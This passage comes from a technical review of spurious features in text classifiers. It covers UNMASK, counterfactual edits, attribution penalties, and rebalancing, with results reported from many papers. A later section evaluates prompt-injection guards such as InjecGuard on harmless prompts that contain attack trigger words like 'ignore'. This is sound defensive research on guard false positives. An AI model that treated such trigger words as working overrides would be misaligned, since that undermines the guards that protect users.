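False positives did fall in a different comparison. With the training method used for HANS, but without its extra weighting, the false positive rate on harmless comments was 0.1 to 6.1 percentage points lower with UNMASK's features than with features from three simpler search methods, across all eight identities. But the classifier also missed more toxic comments about all eight, by 0.9 to 5.9 points. Raising the threshold would also reduce false positives and miss more toxic comments, and there is no comparison at equal recall to show whether UNMASK's features did anything more.

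### A rival to attribution in the search

UNMASK finds candidate features without computing attribution scores, so it can serve as an alternative to attribution in the search as well as a check on it. Its rules can describe relations that single-word scores can't express, such as the relative length of two sentences. When a pair looks like a match because it shares many words, attribution splits the score among those words, and a person has to notice what they have in common.

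Comparing UNMASK with simpler search methods gives some idea of what the rules add. On CivilComments, the ten single words ranked as most associated with the label were all insults, while UNMASK's ten features covered six of the eight identities, missing "male" and "female". With Deep Feature Reweighting on BERT, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% for the single-word ranking, 68.2% when those words also went through UNMASK's statistical filter, and 71.8% for UNMASK. With the HANS training method, the order reversed, with 69.3% for the single-word ranking and 66.0% for UNMASK. Ravuru and Srivastava did not compare their search with one based on attribution.

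A full run on MNLI cost about $10. The main restriction is that every feature must fit into a rule, which excludes topic, style and most properties of images. The search also starts from patterns in the training data, whereas attribution can start from the false positives an operator wants to explain. A team could reasonably take candidates from both and run the same tests on them.

### Edits that change the true label

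If an edit changes the true label, the classifier should change its prediction, and that change will look like dependence on the feature. A human reviewer checked 100 of UNMASK's accepted edits and found the label intact in 49 of 50 comments and 45 of 50 sentence pairs. The five failures among the pairs were borderline, such as softening "never" to "rarely". Even so, a 10% failure rate can matter. If the probability fell by 80 points on those five pairs and not at all on the rest, the average drop would be 8 points, as large as the confirmed effect of negation words.

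Using a second language model as the judge reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 judge models with 90 people on edits meant to change the label. The most reliable judges came from a different model family than the model that made the edits and had no extra training on the dataset. Even the best judge's estimate of how often the label had changed differed from the human estimate by 22.8% on average. Judges with extra training were generally better at classifying the original texts but worse at judging the edits.

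Some features can't be removed without changing the label. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate irrelevant features from necessary ones by asking how likely the label is to change if something else takes the feature's place:

probability of necessity = P(label changes when the feature is replaced | feature and label are present)

This is close to zero for a director's name in a film review, but high for "not" in "The differential will not grow", because removing "not" reverses the claim. An editor who removes "not" but has to preserve the label must express the negation another way.

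UNMASK's example edit leaves the negation in place. The original hypothesis uses "neither" and "no one" to deny that Nepalese temples can be pagodas. GPT-4o replaced these with "cannot" and "unknown", and the Python rule accepted the result because its list of negation words contains "can't" but not "cannot". Such an edit tests whether the classifier depends on particular words, so a classifier that overreacts to negation in general could pass.

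### Edits that change something else

Language models tend to tidy up text when editing it. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects the scores from a reward model, which rates how good a response is. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, so the new first letter may not explain the increase.

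Their remedy is to rewrite twice. With f as the model's score, the two estimates of a feature's effect are:

single rewrite: f(original) − f(feature removed)

double rewrite: f(feature removed, then restored) − f(feature removed)

The restored version of that review also scored −5.6, so the double rewrite correctly estimates an effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, its estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single rewrite's error grew. They repeated the test on a sentiment classifier, with review length as the feature. Both methods found almost no effect, but the single rewrite's estimate drifted as the share of long reviews that were positive grew.

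The correction assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, and that they add to the score independently of the feature. Two rewrites of 25,000 reviews cost about $60. If putting the identity word back into a rewritten false positive does not bring back the high score, the first rewrite probably removed some other cause of it.

Edited images can look unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier may react to that. Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations and Correcting them with an Explanation-based Learning*, swapped small squares between real images instead of masking them. They had planted a mark in the same place in every training image of a clothing class. They then replaced each of the 49 squares in a sneaker image with the matching square from 50 shirt images, and the network's certainty dropped sharply when the marked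 square was replaced. Some swaps of that square had little effect because the shirt was also bright there, so a replacement can accidentally preserve the feature. The experiment covered one small, artificial dataset.

### Features that act in combination

Removing one feature at a time, as occlusion does, can mislead when two features interact. If either of two words is enough to trigger a flag, removing only one changes nothing, so both appear harmless. If the flag requires both words, each gets full credit because removing either one clears it. Testing each word alone and then both together distinguishes the two cases.

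UNMASK normally removes all the confirmed candidates in an input together. This avoids missing redundant features but can attribute one feature's effect to another. Under joint removal, interjections in CivilComments lowered BERT's toxicity score by 24.3 points, but the effect was not significant (p = 0.068) when Ravuru and Srivastava removed only the interjections. Leaving this feature out raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, which is less than the variation between runs.

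Necessary features always act in combination with others, so Joshi and colleagues consider a test that keeps the feature and changes its context until the label changes, but the result then also depends on the new context. They tested a large version of RoBERTa on pairs with high word overlap in which the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. The false-positive rate was 43.8% on HANS and 6.4% on similar pairs from MNLI. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives, and a model can fail on those without relying on overlap. Part of the improvement after UNMASK's repair could likewise come from the model handling unfamiliar sentences better.

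### How much a feature should count

For a feature that carries some real information, the aim is not to bring the classifier's dependence to zero. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, give the example of a film review that contains "8/10". The rating can mislead a classifier when the text is plainly negative, but it helps when the text is ambiguous. They propose that changing a feature should affect the prediction as much as it affects the true label, and estimate the latter from data:

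average effect = average over texts of [ E(label | text with feature) − E(label | text without feature) ]

Nobody has labels for both versions of every text. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, approximated them by matching similar sentences that differ in one word. The most direct method is to train a model g to predict the label, switch the feature on and off in its input, and average the change. But g may itself have learned the spurious correlation. A correction adds a weighted average of g's errors:

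corrected effect = direct effect + (1/n) Σ αᵢ (yᵢ − g(xᵢ))

If P is the probability that a text like xᵢ contains the feature, the weight αᵢ is 1/P when xᵢ contains it and −1/(1 − P) when xᵢ doesn't. Texts that break the usual pattern therefore get large weights. For example, a text that contains the feature when P is 2% has a weight of 50, and a handful of such texts can dominate the estimate. Bansal and Sharma learn the weights directly to make them more stable. In one test with a known effect of 0.3, this cut the error to about a quarter of the direct method's.

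These estimates are least reliable when the spurious correlation is strong. *Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) estimated the effect of a tweet author's race on the tweet's sentiment, which should be zero. When race and sentiment agreed in half of the examples, as they would by chance, two methods estimated the effect at 0.01 and 0.02. At 90% agreement both estimated 0.27, and at 99% they estimated 0.31 and 0.37.

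Kumar and colleagues train the classifier to match the estimates anyway, and prove for a simple linear case that estimates can be enough if they rank the features correctly. When GPT-3 altered the racial cues in the tweets, their classifier's predictions changed less than those of any other method. A competing method had higher average accuracy across groups but produced a classifier that depended on race more than one trained the ordinary way. When people already know that a feature should have no effect, as with an identity word that is not an insult, they can set the target to zero without estimating it.

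## Retraining with a penalty on attribution scores

Once a test confirms that a classifier relies on a spurious feature, an engineer can retrain it with an attribution penalty, a term in the training loss that grows with the attribution scores of chosen features. Ordinary training reinforces any pattern that improves predictions on the training data, including a spurious one. The penalty raises the loss when the classifier relies on the chosen features but leaves them in the input, so the classifier can still use them where they improve predictions enough to offset the penalty.

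### The training loss

For one training example, the new loss is

loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ aᵢ²

Here aᵢ is the attribution score of a listed feature, the sum runs over all listed features in the input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring penalizes negative scores as much as positive scores of the same size.

The linear toxicity classifier from the first section gave identity words a weight of 2. With an empty comment as the baseline, the attribution score of a single identity word equals its weight w, so the penalty is λw². Suppose that the other weights stay fixed and that the ordinary loss rises by 0.1 × (w − 2)² as w moves away from 2. The total loss is then lowest at w = 2 / (1 + 10λ).

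| λ | Weight of identity words | Output for "I am gay!!" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | Flagged |
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.5 | Passed |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.3 | Passed |

An abusive comment with the same three counts, in which the identity word is itself the insult, would also drop below the threshold. A linear model can't separate the two comments. The hope is that a neural network, which can use context, will learn to do so when it is penalized for relying on the word alone.

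In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) introduced this kind of loss for neural networks, using the plain gradient as the attribution score. They tested it on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The same network reached 96% test accuracy on digits without squares and 55% on digits with them. Retraining with a penalty on the gradient inside the square brought accuracy back to about 96%.

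They preferred a penalty over deleting the marked pixels because human annotations can be imprecise and a feature may be irrelevant in one input but useful in another.

The plain gradient is zero where the output has levelled off, so a penalty on it vanishes there even if the feature raised the output. A penalty on integrated gradients still applies.

### Comments on Wikipedia

Liu and Avci used integrated gradients for their penalty on identity words. They compared it with ordinary training and two simpler fixes. One gave comments with identity words ten times the weight in training, and the other replaced every identity word with the same placeholder. They also tried training the model normally, then adding the penalty for two extra passes over the data.

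The table covers test comments that contain identity words. The paper gives errors as shares of all these comments. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, imply that about 13% of the comments were toxic. The last two columns show the false-positive rate and recall, estimated using that share.

| Training | False positives | False negatives | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
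| Ordinary | 1.1% | 5.7% | 1.3% | 57% |
| Extra weight | 1.2% | 5.5% | 1.4% | 59% |
| Placeholder | 0.8% | 8.1% | 0.9% | 39% |
| Penalty | 0.8% | 5.8% | 0.9% | 56% |
| Penalty added afterwards | 0.7% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 52% |

The penalty removed about a quarter of the false positives and left recall almost unchanged, so a stricter threshold is unlikely to explain this result. The placeholder removed as many false positives but made the classifier miss far more toxic comments.

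It is less certain that the fall in false positives is larger than the variation between training runs. The figures are averages of five runs, and the paper gives a maximum variance of 0.001 for the whole table. If 0.001 is a statistical variance, at least one measure had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, ten times the fall. If the paper means a standard deviation, the fall is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

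The extra-weight classifier also separated toxic comments from harmless ones better than its false positives suggest. It ranked a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 94.5% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the penalty classifier and 91.0% for the one trained normally. With a different threshold, it might have matched the penalty classifier on these comments.

On all test comments, with or without identity words, false positives fell from 1.0% to 0.9% and false negatives from 3.5% to 3.2%. The extra-weight classifier had rates of 0.9% and 3.4%.

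The most striking result comes from artificial sentences made by putting identity words into templates such as "I am ..." and "I hate ...". Liu and Avci measured the false-positive equality difference, which is

Σ over identity words of | overall false-positive rate − false-positive rate for that word |

The equality difference for false positives fell from 2.77 to 0.01, so the classifier had almost stopped treating identity words differently from one another. For false negatives, it fell from 3.51 to 0.11. But a classifier that flagged every sentence would score zero on both, as does the placeholder method, which makes all the identity words identical. The paper gives no overall false-positive rate for these sentences, but it does show that the penalised classifier ranked toxic sentences above harmless ones more reliably (95.2% of the time, up from 88.5%), which equal treatment alone doesn't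 guarantee. Extra weight did not reduce the equality difference for false positives, which was 2.90.

The penalty also changed how the network represented the words. In the ordinary classifier, the words with embeddings closest to that of "gay" were nearly all insults, whereas in the penalised one the closest embedding was that of the padding token, which fills out short comments.

Adding the penalty increased training time from one minute to 30. Each training step computes the gradient of the loss, and the penalty adds terms to the loss that are themselves gradients, taken at 50 points along the line from the baseline to the input. Using 10 points reduced the time to six minutes.

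### Hate speech and newspaper articles

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) applied a penalty on attribution scores to BERT. They trained one classifier on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and another on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The Gab classifier flagged a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred between black Africans as hate speech.

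To choose words for the penalty, they trained a simple linear classifier on word counts and picked 25 group terms from its most heavily weighted words, including "muslim", "gay", "black", "white" and "women". They used ten of these for Stormfront.

Their attribution score, sampling and occlusion, modifies ordinary occlusion. It works as follows:

1. A language model replaces the words near the identity word with other plausible words.
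2. The classifier scores the new text with the identity word and with the word masked.
3. After repeating this for several sampled contexts, one averages the differences.

In symbols, with s as the classifier's raw score for hate minus its raw score for no hate:

φ(w) = average over sampled contexts of [ s(text with w) − s(text with w masked) ]

Averaging over contexts matters because an identity word can be part of a hateful phrase. Suppose a word raises the score by 3 in a hateful post but by 0 in four other contexts. Plain occlusion on the hateful post gives a penalty of 3² = 9, which discourages the classifier from using the phrase as evidence of hate. If the sampling step produces all five contexts, the average increase is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.36. The classifier can therefore stop relying on the word alone but still use it in combination with other words.

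To measure false positives, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing the 25 words and assumed that none was hate speech, apart from quotations. Because every article in this challenge set is treated as non-hateful, the false-positive rate is 100% minus the accuracy. The last column below gives the approximate false-positive rate on ordinary Gab posts, calculated from the average precision and recall on a test set of 372 hateful posts and 1,214 others.

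| Training on Gab | False-positive rate, articles | Recall, Gab | False-positive rate, Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 22.2% | 66.8% | 8.8% |
| Identity words deleted | 10.2% | 60.1% | 8.8% |
| Plain occlusion penalty | 10.6% | 69.7% | 13.9% |
| Sampling and occlusion, weak (λ = 0.1) | 16.8% | 69.0% | 9.0% |
| Sampling and occlusion, strong (λ = 1) | 9.9% | 69.4% | 11.8% |

The strong penalty more than halved the false-positive rate on the articles. Deleting the words lowered it about as much, but the resulting classifier caught fewer hateful posts. These results are averages of ten runs, with standard deviations of 3 to 5 points on the articles, so the strong penalty's result is unlikely to be due to chance.

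On Gab, however, the strong penalty raised the false-positive rate by about a third. An operator moderating Gab would have seen more false positives, unless harmless posts with identity words were much more common there than in the test set. Part of the increase may be due to the threshold, because recall also rose by 2.6 points. The weak penalty looks better for such an operator, because it reduced false positives on the articles by a quarter and left the rate on Gab nearly unchanged.

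Raising the classification threshold might have removed many of the false positives on the articles without an attribution penalty. When training on Gab, Kennedy and colleagues gave hateful posts ten times the weight of others. In an otherwise well-calibrated classifier, this multiplies the predicted odds of "hate" by ten, so a post reaches the 0.5 threshold when its probability of being hateful is 1 in 11. They did not compare the methods at equal recall.

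The effect was smaller on Stormfront. The strong penalty lowered the false-positive rate on 5,000 articles from 7.7% to 4.6% and left recall unchanged at 54%. The false-positive rate on Stormfront sentences rose from about 5.6% to 6.0%.

The penalty took less compute than the one on Wikipedia comments. A pass over the Gab data took about 20 minutes with sampling and occlusion, 13 with plain occlusion and 5 with neither.

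### The 2021 reproduction

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran most of these experiments, largely with the original code. These are their results for Gab, with the last column computed as before:

| Training on Gab | False-positive rate, articles | Recall, Gab | False-positive rate, Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 29.5% | 57.7% | 9.6% |
| Identity words deleted | 15.7% | 56.0% | 11.6% |
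| Plain occlusion penalty | 9.8% | 60.3% | 18.7% |
| Sampling and occlusion, weak | 25.4% | 66.2% | 12.2% |

The weak penalty again lowered the rate on the articles, by 4.1 points compared with 5.4 in the original. With standard deviations of 4.7 and 5.7 points, a difference of 4.1 could be due to chance even if each figure averages ten runs. Purohit and colleagues write that they did not have time to repeat the sampling-and-occlusion runs as often as they wanted. They did not rerun the strong penalty on Gab, so the original study's best result remains untested.

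They did test the strong penalty on Stormfront, and the rate on the articles rose from 8.1% to 9.1%. They nevertheless list the Stormfront improvements among the claims they reproduced.

Their table probably contains errors. The average F1 score over several runs cannot exceed the F1 score calculated from average precision and average recall, but it does in three rows, including the one for plain occlusion on Gab.

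The best-supported result is that discouraging BERT from using identity words makes it flag fewer news articles that contain them. In both studies of Gab, plain occlusion cut the share of these articles flagged by half or more, and deletion cut it by nearly half or more. The case for the more elaborate score is weaker. It was meant to preserve detection of hate speech, and it raised recall on Gab in both studies, but plain occlusion raised recall too. Its clearest advantage is that it increased false positives on Gab less than plain occlusion did.

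None of the penalties lowered the false-positive rate on ordinary Gab posts in either study. They reduced false positives only on text unlike the training data, so a reader who saw only the results on the articles would wrongly conclude that the classifier produced fewer false positives in general.

Purohit and colleagues added a collection of tweets, and the results there were very different. Calculated from their precision and recall, the false-positive rate on ordinary tweets fell from about 7.4% to 1.9% with the strong penalty and to 1.4% with plain occlusion, and recall rose by 4 to 6 points. Deleting the identity words left the rate at about 7.2%. If reliance on those words had caused most of the false positives, deleting them should have helped too. The penalty may have worked by making the network fit the training data less closely, as in the visual question answering study where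 irrelevant guidance helped as much as relevant guidance. A penalty on randomly chosen words would have tested this, but neither hate-speech study included one, nor did Liu and Avci.

A larger recent comparison leaves open whether such penalties reduce false positives. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) trained hate-speech classifiers with penalties based on several attribution methods and measured differences in error rates between social groups. The most consistent improvement was a smaller gap in false-negative rates, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. The main benefit was therefore on missed toxic comments, as in the earlier CivilComments repairs. The gap in false-positive rates had little room to shrink. In ordinary BERT, the measure of differences between groups was 10.0 points for false negatives and 0.5 for false positives on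 comments about race, and 12.0 and 0.03 on comments about gender. Because these results compare groups, they don't show whether the overall false-positive rate fell.

### A low score without less reliance

Training can lower a feature's attribution score without reducing the classifier's reliance on the feature. The score is only one measure of reliance, and any change that lowers the score reduces the penalty.

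Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) show this with a related method in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained sentiment classifiers to give high attribution scores to words that people had marked as reasons for the label, and low scores to the rest. The simplest score they used in training was the attention in the network's last layer. They then computed other attribution scores on the same classifiers and checked how often a marked word ranked above an unmarked one, which would happen 50% of the time in a random ranking.

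| Training | Last-layer attention | Gradient times input | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6% | 50.7% | 57.5% |
| Guided by last-layer attention | 78.6% | 50.6% | 57.8% |
| Guided by attention across all layers, strictly enforced | 63.2% | 67.6% | 81.3% |

DecompX traces each word's contribution through the whole network. Guiding the last layer greatly changed that layer's scores but had almost no effect on the other two, because the earlier layers could still mix information from unmarked words into the final result. Accuracy on reviews from other sources still tended to improve slightly, so the gain did not come from greater reliance on the marked words.

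The last row shows that real change is possible, with some loss of performance. When Ferreira and colleagues used a score that covers every layer and pushed the extra loss close to its minimum, all the attribution methods showed a shift towards the marked words. The average F1 score fell from 94.4% to 91.1% on the original test data and also fell on all the outside datasets.

Researchers still train hate-speech classifiers so that their attribution scores match the words that humans marked. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) adds a penalty for mismatches to the ordinary loss, but only for posts whose true label is harmful. The penalty therefore gives the classifier no direct guidance on harmless posts, which are the ones that become false positives.

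A penalty on integrated gradients or occlusion scores is harder to satisfy in this way, since both methods measure a word's effect on the final output. Wang and colleagues tested which scores remain informative after training with a penalty. In each comment, they swapped the identity word for one naming another group, recorded how much the prediction changed, and checked whether comments with larger changes also had higher attribution scores. After training with penalties, attention scores tracked these changes much less well, especially if the penalty had also used attention. Occlusion scores tracked them about as well as before.

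They also found that average attribution on identity words was a poor guide to which of several classifiers treated groups most equally. Swapping the identity words in validation data was more reliable and usually took less computation. The same kind of edit can check a penalised classifier without relying on the attribution score, which the penalty has already lowered.

### Penalising the steepest slope nearby

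A gradient penalty has another gap, because it measures the slope only at the training inputs. Suppose z is 0 when a spurious feature is absent and 1 when it is present, and a network's output depends on it as

f(z) = 3z² − 2z³

The output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature z goes from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), so the network relies on the feature completely. But the slope is 6z(1 − z), which is zero at both values, so the gradient penalty is zero if every training input has z = 0 or z = 1.

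Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, close this gap with a method called R4. It searches the surroundings of each training input, changing only the features marked as spurious, and penalises the steepest slope it finds:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε of ‖ m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ) ‖

Here m is a mask with 1 for spurious features and 0 for the others, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, ξ is the change to the input, and ε limits the size of ξ. In the example, a search that extends at least half a unit from either input would find the slope of 1.5 at z = 0.5.

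This works because an output cannot change much over a short distance unless it is steep somewhere along the way. If the slope is at most δ everywhere within distance ε, changing the spurious features by up to ε changes the output by at most δ × ε. (The paper gives a looser limit and reaches it through the mistaken claim that a small slope implies small curvature. The simpler limit doesn't need that claim.)

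Finding the exact maximum is impractical for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it in three ways:

- **Rand-R4** tries random changes to the spurious features and keeps the worst result.
- **Adv-R4** searches for a bad change step by step, as in methods for fooling image classifiers.
- **Cert-R4** calculates a range that must contain every possible slope and penalises its extremes. It cannot overlook a steep region, but it overestimates the slope, and the calculation works poorly on large networks. The paper has no Cert-R4 results for BERT.

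Words can't change by small amounts, so for text the first two versions swap spurious words for others from a list and measure the gradient after each swap.

The table compares accuracy on the worst group. Every positive film review in the training set began with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", while each test review contained one of the two words at random. The backgrounds of the plant images correlate with the class.

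| Data | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Best version of R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with grey squares | 22.4% | 85.4% | 94.7% (Cert) |
| Skin lesions | 51.7% | 63.0% | 78.2% (Rand) |
| Plants | 52.5% | 64.8% | 82.3% (Cert) |
| Film reviews (BERT) | 0.1% | 64.7% | 83.0% (Adv) |

Picking the best of three versions for each dataset makes R4 look somewhat better than it is, and the film-review results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 20 points for the gradient penalty and 12 for Adv-R4. The result on the digits is the clearest, since Cert-R4's standard deviation there was only 0.4 points. Ghitu and colleagues report no false-positive rates, so these gains could come from fewer false positives or fewer false negatives.

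They also did not compare R4 with a penalty on integrated gradients, which already covers part of the same gap. In the example above, integrated gradients with a baseline of z = 0 gives the feature its full score of 1. However, this penalty protects only along the straight line to the baseline, while R4 covers every direction within its range.

One of their side experiments raises doubts about the older penalties. Like the original loss of Ross and colleagues, most of these methods include weight decay, a standard term that keeps all of a network's weights small. On the digits, the older methods' results barely changed with the share of training images that had masks, but changed a lot with the amount of weight decay. Much of these methods' benefit may therefore have come from keeping the weights small. Cert-R4 needed no weight decay and failed only when it had no masks at all.

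### Choosing the strength and the features

Developers usually choose a setting such as λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy. If the validation data contains the same spurious pattern as the training data, this method favours a weak penalty or none. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the ordinary loss are about the same size. In their tests, a λ ten times too large or too small did little harm, but a much larger one left the network no better than chance. A team with a challenge set can use half of it to choose λ and the other half to report results, provided the team also tracks recall and false positives on ordinary data.

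The penalty covers only the features on the list. The 25 words used for Gab do not include "hindu" or "disabled", both of which *Lost in Moderation* found among the main contributors to false positives in commercial moderation services. A list that is too broad can also reduce accuracy. When Ghitu and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into their image masks, enlarging the masks hurt accuracy most, because the penalty then discouraged the use of genuine evidence. Shrinking them had little effect. Listing insults along with identity words would be the equivalent mistake in a toxicity filter.

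A network may also replace one shortcut with another. After training with the penalty on the Gab dataset, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words by average attribution, and words such as "traitor" and "rotting" rose into the top 20. Kennedy and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier had learned the language of hate speech. But the new top 20 also included "stayed", "alive" and "ought", which are no better evidence of hate than the words they displaced.

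Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, are sceptical of this approach. They argue that the ordinary loss and the penalty can pull the network's weights in opposite directions, leaving it stuck with a poor compromise. In their tests on small image datasets, the gradient penalty rarely beat ordinary training. Those tests mostly concerned scarce data, so they provide little evidence about penalising a feature already known to be spurious. For that case, Tao and Shokri consider it simpler and more effective to remove the feature from the data. The Wikipedia and Gab experiments partly contradict this, since hiding or deleting identity words lowered false positives about as much as the best penalties but made the classifiers miss more abuse.

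## Removing the feature or rebalancing the training data

Besides adding an attribution penalty to the training objective, an engineer can change the training data so that relying on the spurious feature no longer improves predictions. The options are to delete the feature, add negative examples that contain it, add counterfactual edits of existing examples, or refit only the network's last layer on data in which the feature and the label are unrelated.

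### Deleting the feature

Deleting the feature takes the least work of any fix. It works well when the feature is useless for every input and the operator can also remove it from live inputs, as with the recording time of a network flow. It works badly when either condition fails. Hate-speech classifiers trained without identity words missed more abuse, and an intrusion detector without addresses and ports stopped catching DNS beaconing. The skin-lesion network trained on patch-free photographs still changed many diagnoses when a patch appeared.

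### Adding harmless examples

Some features occur in many true positives, so deleting them would lower recall too much. For example, a prompt-injection guard needs the word "ignore" to recognise many attacks, but harmless prompts contain it too. If such harmless prompts are rare in the training data, the obvious remedy is to add more of them.

*InjecGuard*, which introduces a guard model of the same name, reports the problem in a competing guard, ProtectAIv2, which classified the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" as an attack. A plot in the paper shows that ProtectAIv2's attention weights peaked sharply at "ignore".

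To measure how common such errors were, the developers built NotInject. They ranked words by frequency in attacks and, separately, in harmless prompts, then looked for words that ranked much higher in attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise narrowed the list to 113 trigger words, and GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless prompts, each containing one, two or three of them. The four existing open-source guards in the study classified between 0.9% and 56.6% of these prompts correctly. The three that caught more than 90% of attacks flagged at least 94% of the harmless prompts.

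The repair works as follows:

1. Train the guard on 20 public datasets, plus 435 generated attacks in formats such as emails and CSV files.
2. Feed every token in the guard's vocabulary (a word or part of a word) to the trained guard by itself. A single token can't be an attack, so each one that the guard flags is an error.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using random combinations of one, two or three flagged tokens, and have a language model check them.
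4. Add the sentences to the training data as negatives and retrain the guard from scratch.

The published list of training data includes 762 of these sentences, presumably those that passed the check, among about 61,000 harmless prompts. The table shows accuracy at each stage. The figure for attacks in the last row is calculated from the paper's average.

| Training | Harmless, with trigger words | Ordinary harmless | Attacks |
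|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| Generated attacks added | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Harmless sentences also added, retrained from scratch | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |
| Harmless sentences also added, existing guard fine-tuned | 68.1% | 82.1% | 74.8% |

Adding the harmless sentences and retraining cut the false-positive rate on NotInject from 35.7% to 12.7%, or from 121 prompts to 43. The rate on ordinary harmless prompts fell from 18.6% to 14.3%. The guard caught slightly more attacks than before, so a stricter threshold doesn't explain the improvement. Fine-tuning the existing guard on the same sentences helped much less.

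The second row shows how easily a shortcut can get stronger. Adding 435 attacks without matching harmless examples raised recall by almost 6 points, but it also raised false positives on NotInject from 84 to 121.

Increasing the number of added sentences from 500 to 2,000 raised the guard's accuracy on NotInject from 74.6% to 92.6%, but reduced the share of attacks it caught from 80.6% to 71.1%. The developers chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on these same test sets, so the reported result is slightly inflated.

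They also tried an existing repair for spurious words, published with the method that compares film and restaurant reviews. With this repair, the guard did almost as well on NotInject (86.7%) as with the added sentences, but it caught only 65.5% of attacks, 12 points fewer.

The single-token test is similar to attribution but cruder. It runs the classifier on one word alone, whereas occlusion removes one word and keeps the rest of the text. The test can miss a word that pushes many harmless sentences over the threshold but isn't enough on its own. In the linear toxicity classifier from the first section, an identity word alone gives −2 + 2 = 0, which is not above the threshold, so the test would miss it. An insult alone gives −2 + 3 = 1, so the test would list it, even though the classifier is supposed to react to insults. The test makes more sense for classifiers that detect injection attacks,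 where no single word should trigger a flag.

A bigger concern is that the added sentences closely resemble the test sentences. GPT-4o-mini wrote both from the same prompt, with one to three suspicious words in each sentence, so the guard may have learned to recognise that kind of sentence. The repair cut the false-positive rate by almost two thirds on NotInject, but by about a quarter, from 12.1% to 8.9%, on difficult harmless prompts from a separate benchmark called PINT.

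### Harmless prompts from other sources

Shire and Kim (2026) tested how far this kind of repair generalizes in *PIDS-Bench*. They trained two networks, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, five times each with extra harmless prompts that resemble attacks and five times each without them, keeping everything else the same. Their test set contains 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as computer security. Of these, 600 follow guidelines written for the benchmark and 872 come from public collections.

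The extra examples removed nearly all false positives on the purpose-written prompts. On the public prompts, the false-positive rate stayed far above the 10% target, and adding more examples of the same kind didn't help. An audit of 200 test prompts found only three that weren't clearly harmless, so wrong labels can't explain many of these false positives. Shire and Kim did not test whether training on harmless prompts from the public collections would work better.

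Without the extra examples, no threshold brought the false positive rate on public prompts down to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or above on the ordinary test. The lowest rates were 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT. The threshold with the best validation F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across the five DeBERTa runs, which is another reason not to compare guards at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

*CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) reports a similar pattern. It used GPT-4o to work NotInject's trigger words into harmless requests to, for example, a film or stock-market assistant, and trained guards on some of these requests. The guards flagged between 0% and 2.1% of new requests of the same kind, but 21.0% of NotInject itself, even though the trigger words came from there.

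Kholkar and Ahuja also report that InjecGuard flagged at least 98% of harmless requests in five of their six subject areas and missed at least 98% of attacks in the same five. This combination is hard to believe, and swapped labels would produce it.

InjecGuard's false-positive rate in other tests depends heavily on the source of the harmless inputs. The last row comes from *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026), which used 700 inputs from tasks such as spam detection and summarisation.

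| Harmless inputs | InjecGuard's false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| WildGuard benchmark | 23.9% |
| NotInject | 12.7% |
| PINT, difficult prompts | 8.9% |
| PINT, benign prompts | 4.6% |
| Seven routine language tasks | 2.4% |

Newer guards do better than InjecGuard on NotInject. InjecGuard's false-positive rate was 8.8% with one trigger word, 10.6% with two and 18.6% with three. In *Safety Reconstructed*, the rate for Granite, the guard most affected by extra trigger words, peaked at 10.6%, and the other guards stayed below 4%. But these newer figures come from general safety guards, which are designed to detect harmful content rather than injection attacks specifically. Llama Guard 3, for example, flagged only one of the 339 NotInject prompts, but it detected only 28% of the attacks in InjecGuard's tests.

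### Adding and removing objects in photographs

Counterfactual examples work well for features that an engineer can add or remove cleanly, with a known effect on the label. In the racket detector's case, for example, covering a person in a photograph doesn't change whether the photograph contains a racket. Plumb and colleagues' repair method, SPIRE, uses such edits to make rackets equally common in photographs with and without people.

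The simplest version assumes that half of the photographs contain a racket and half contain a person. With 200 training photographs and a strong link between the two objects, SPIRE adds these edited copies:

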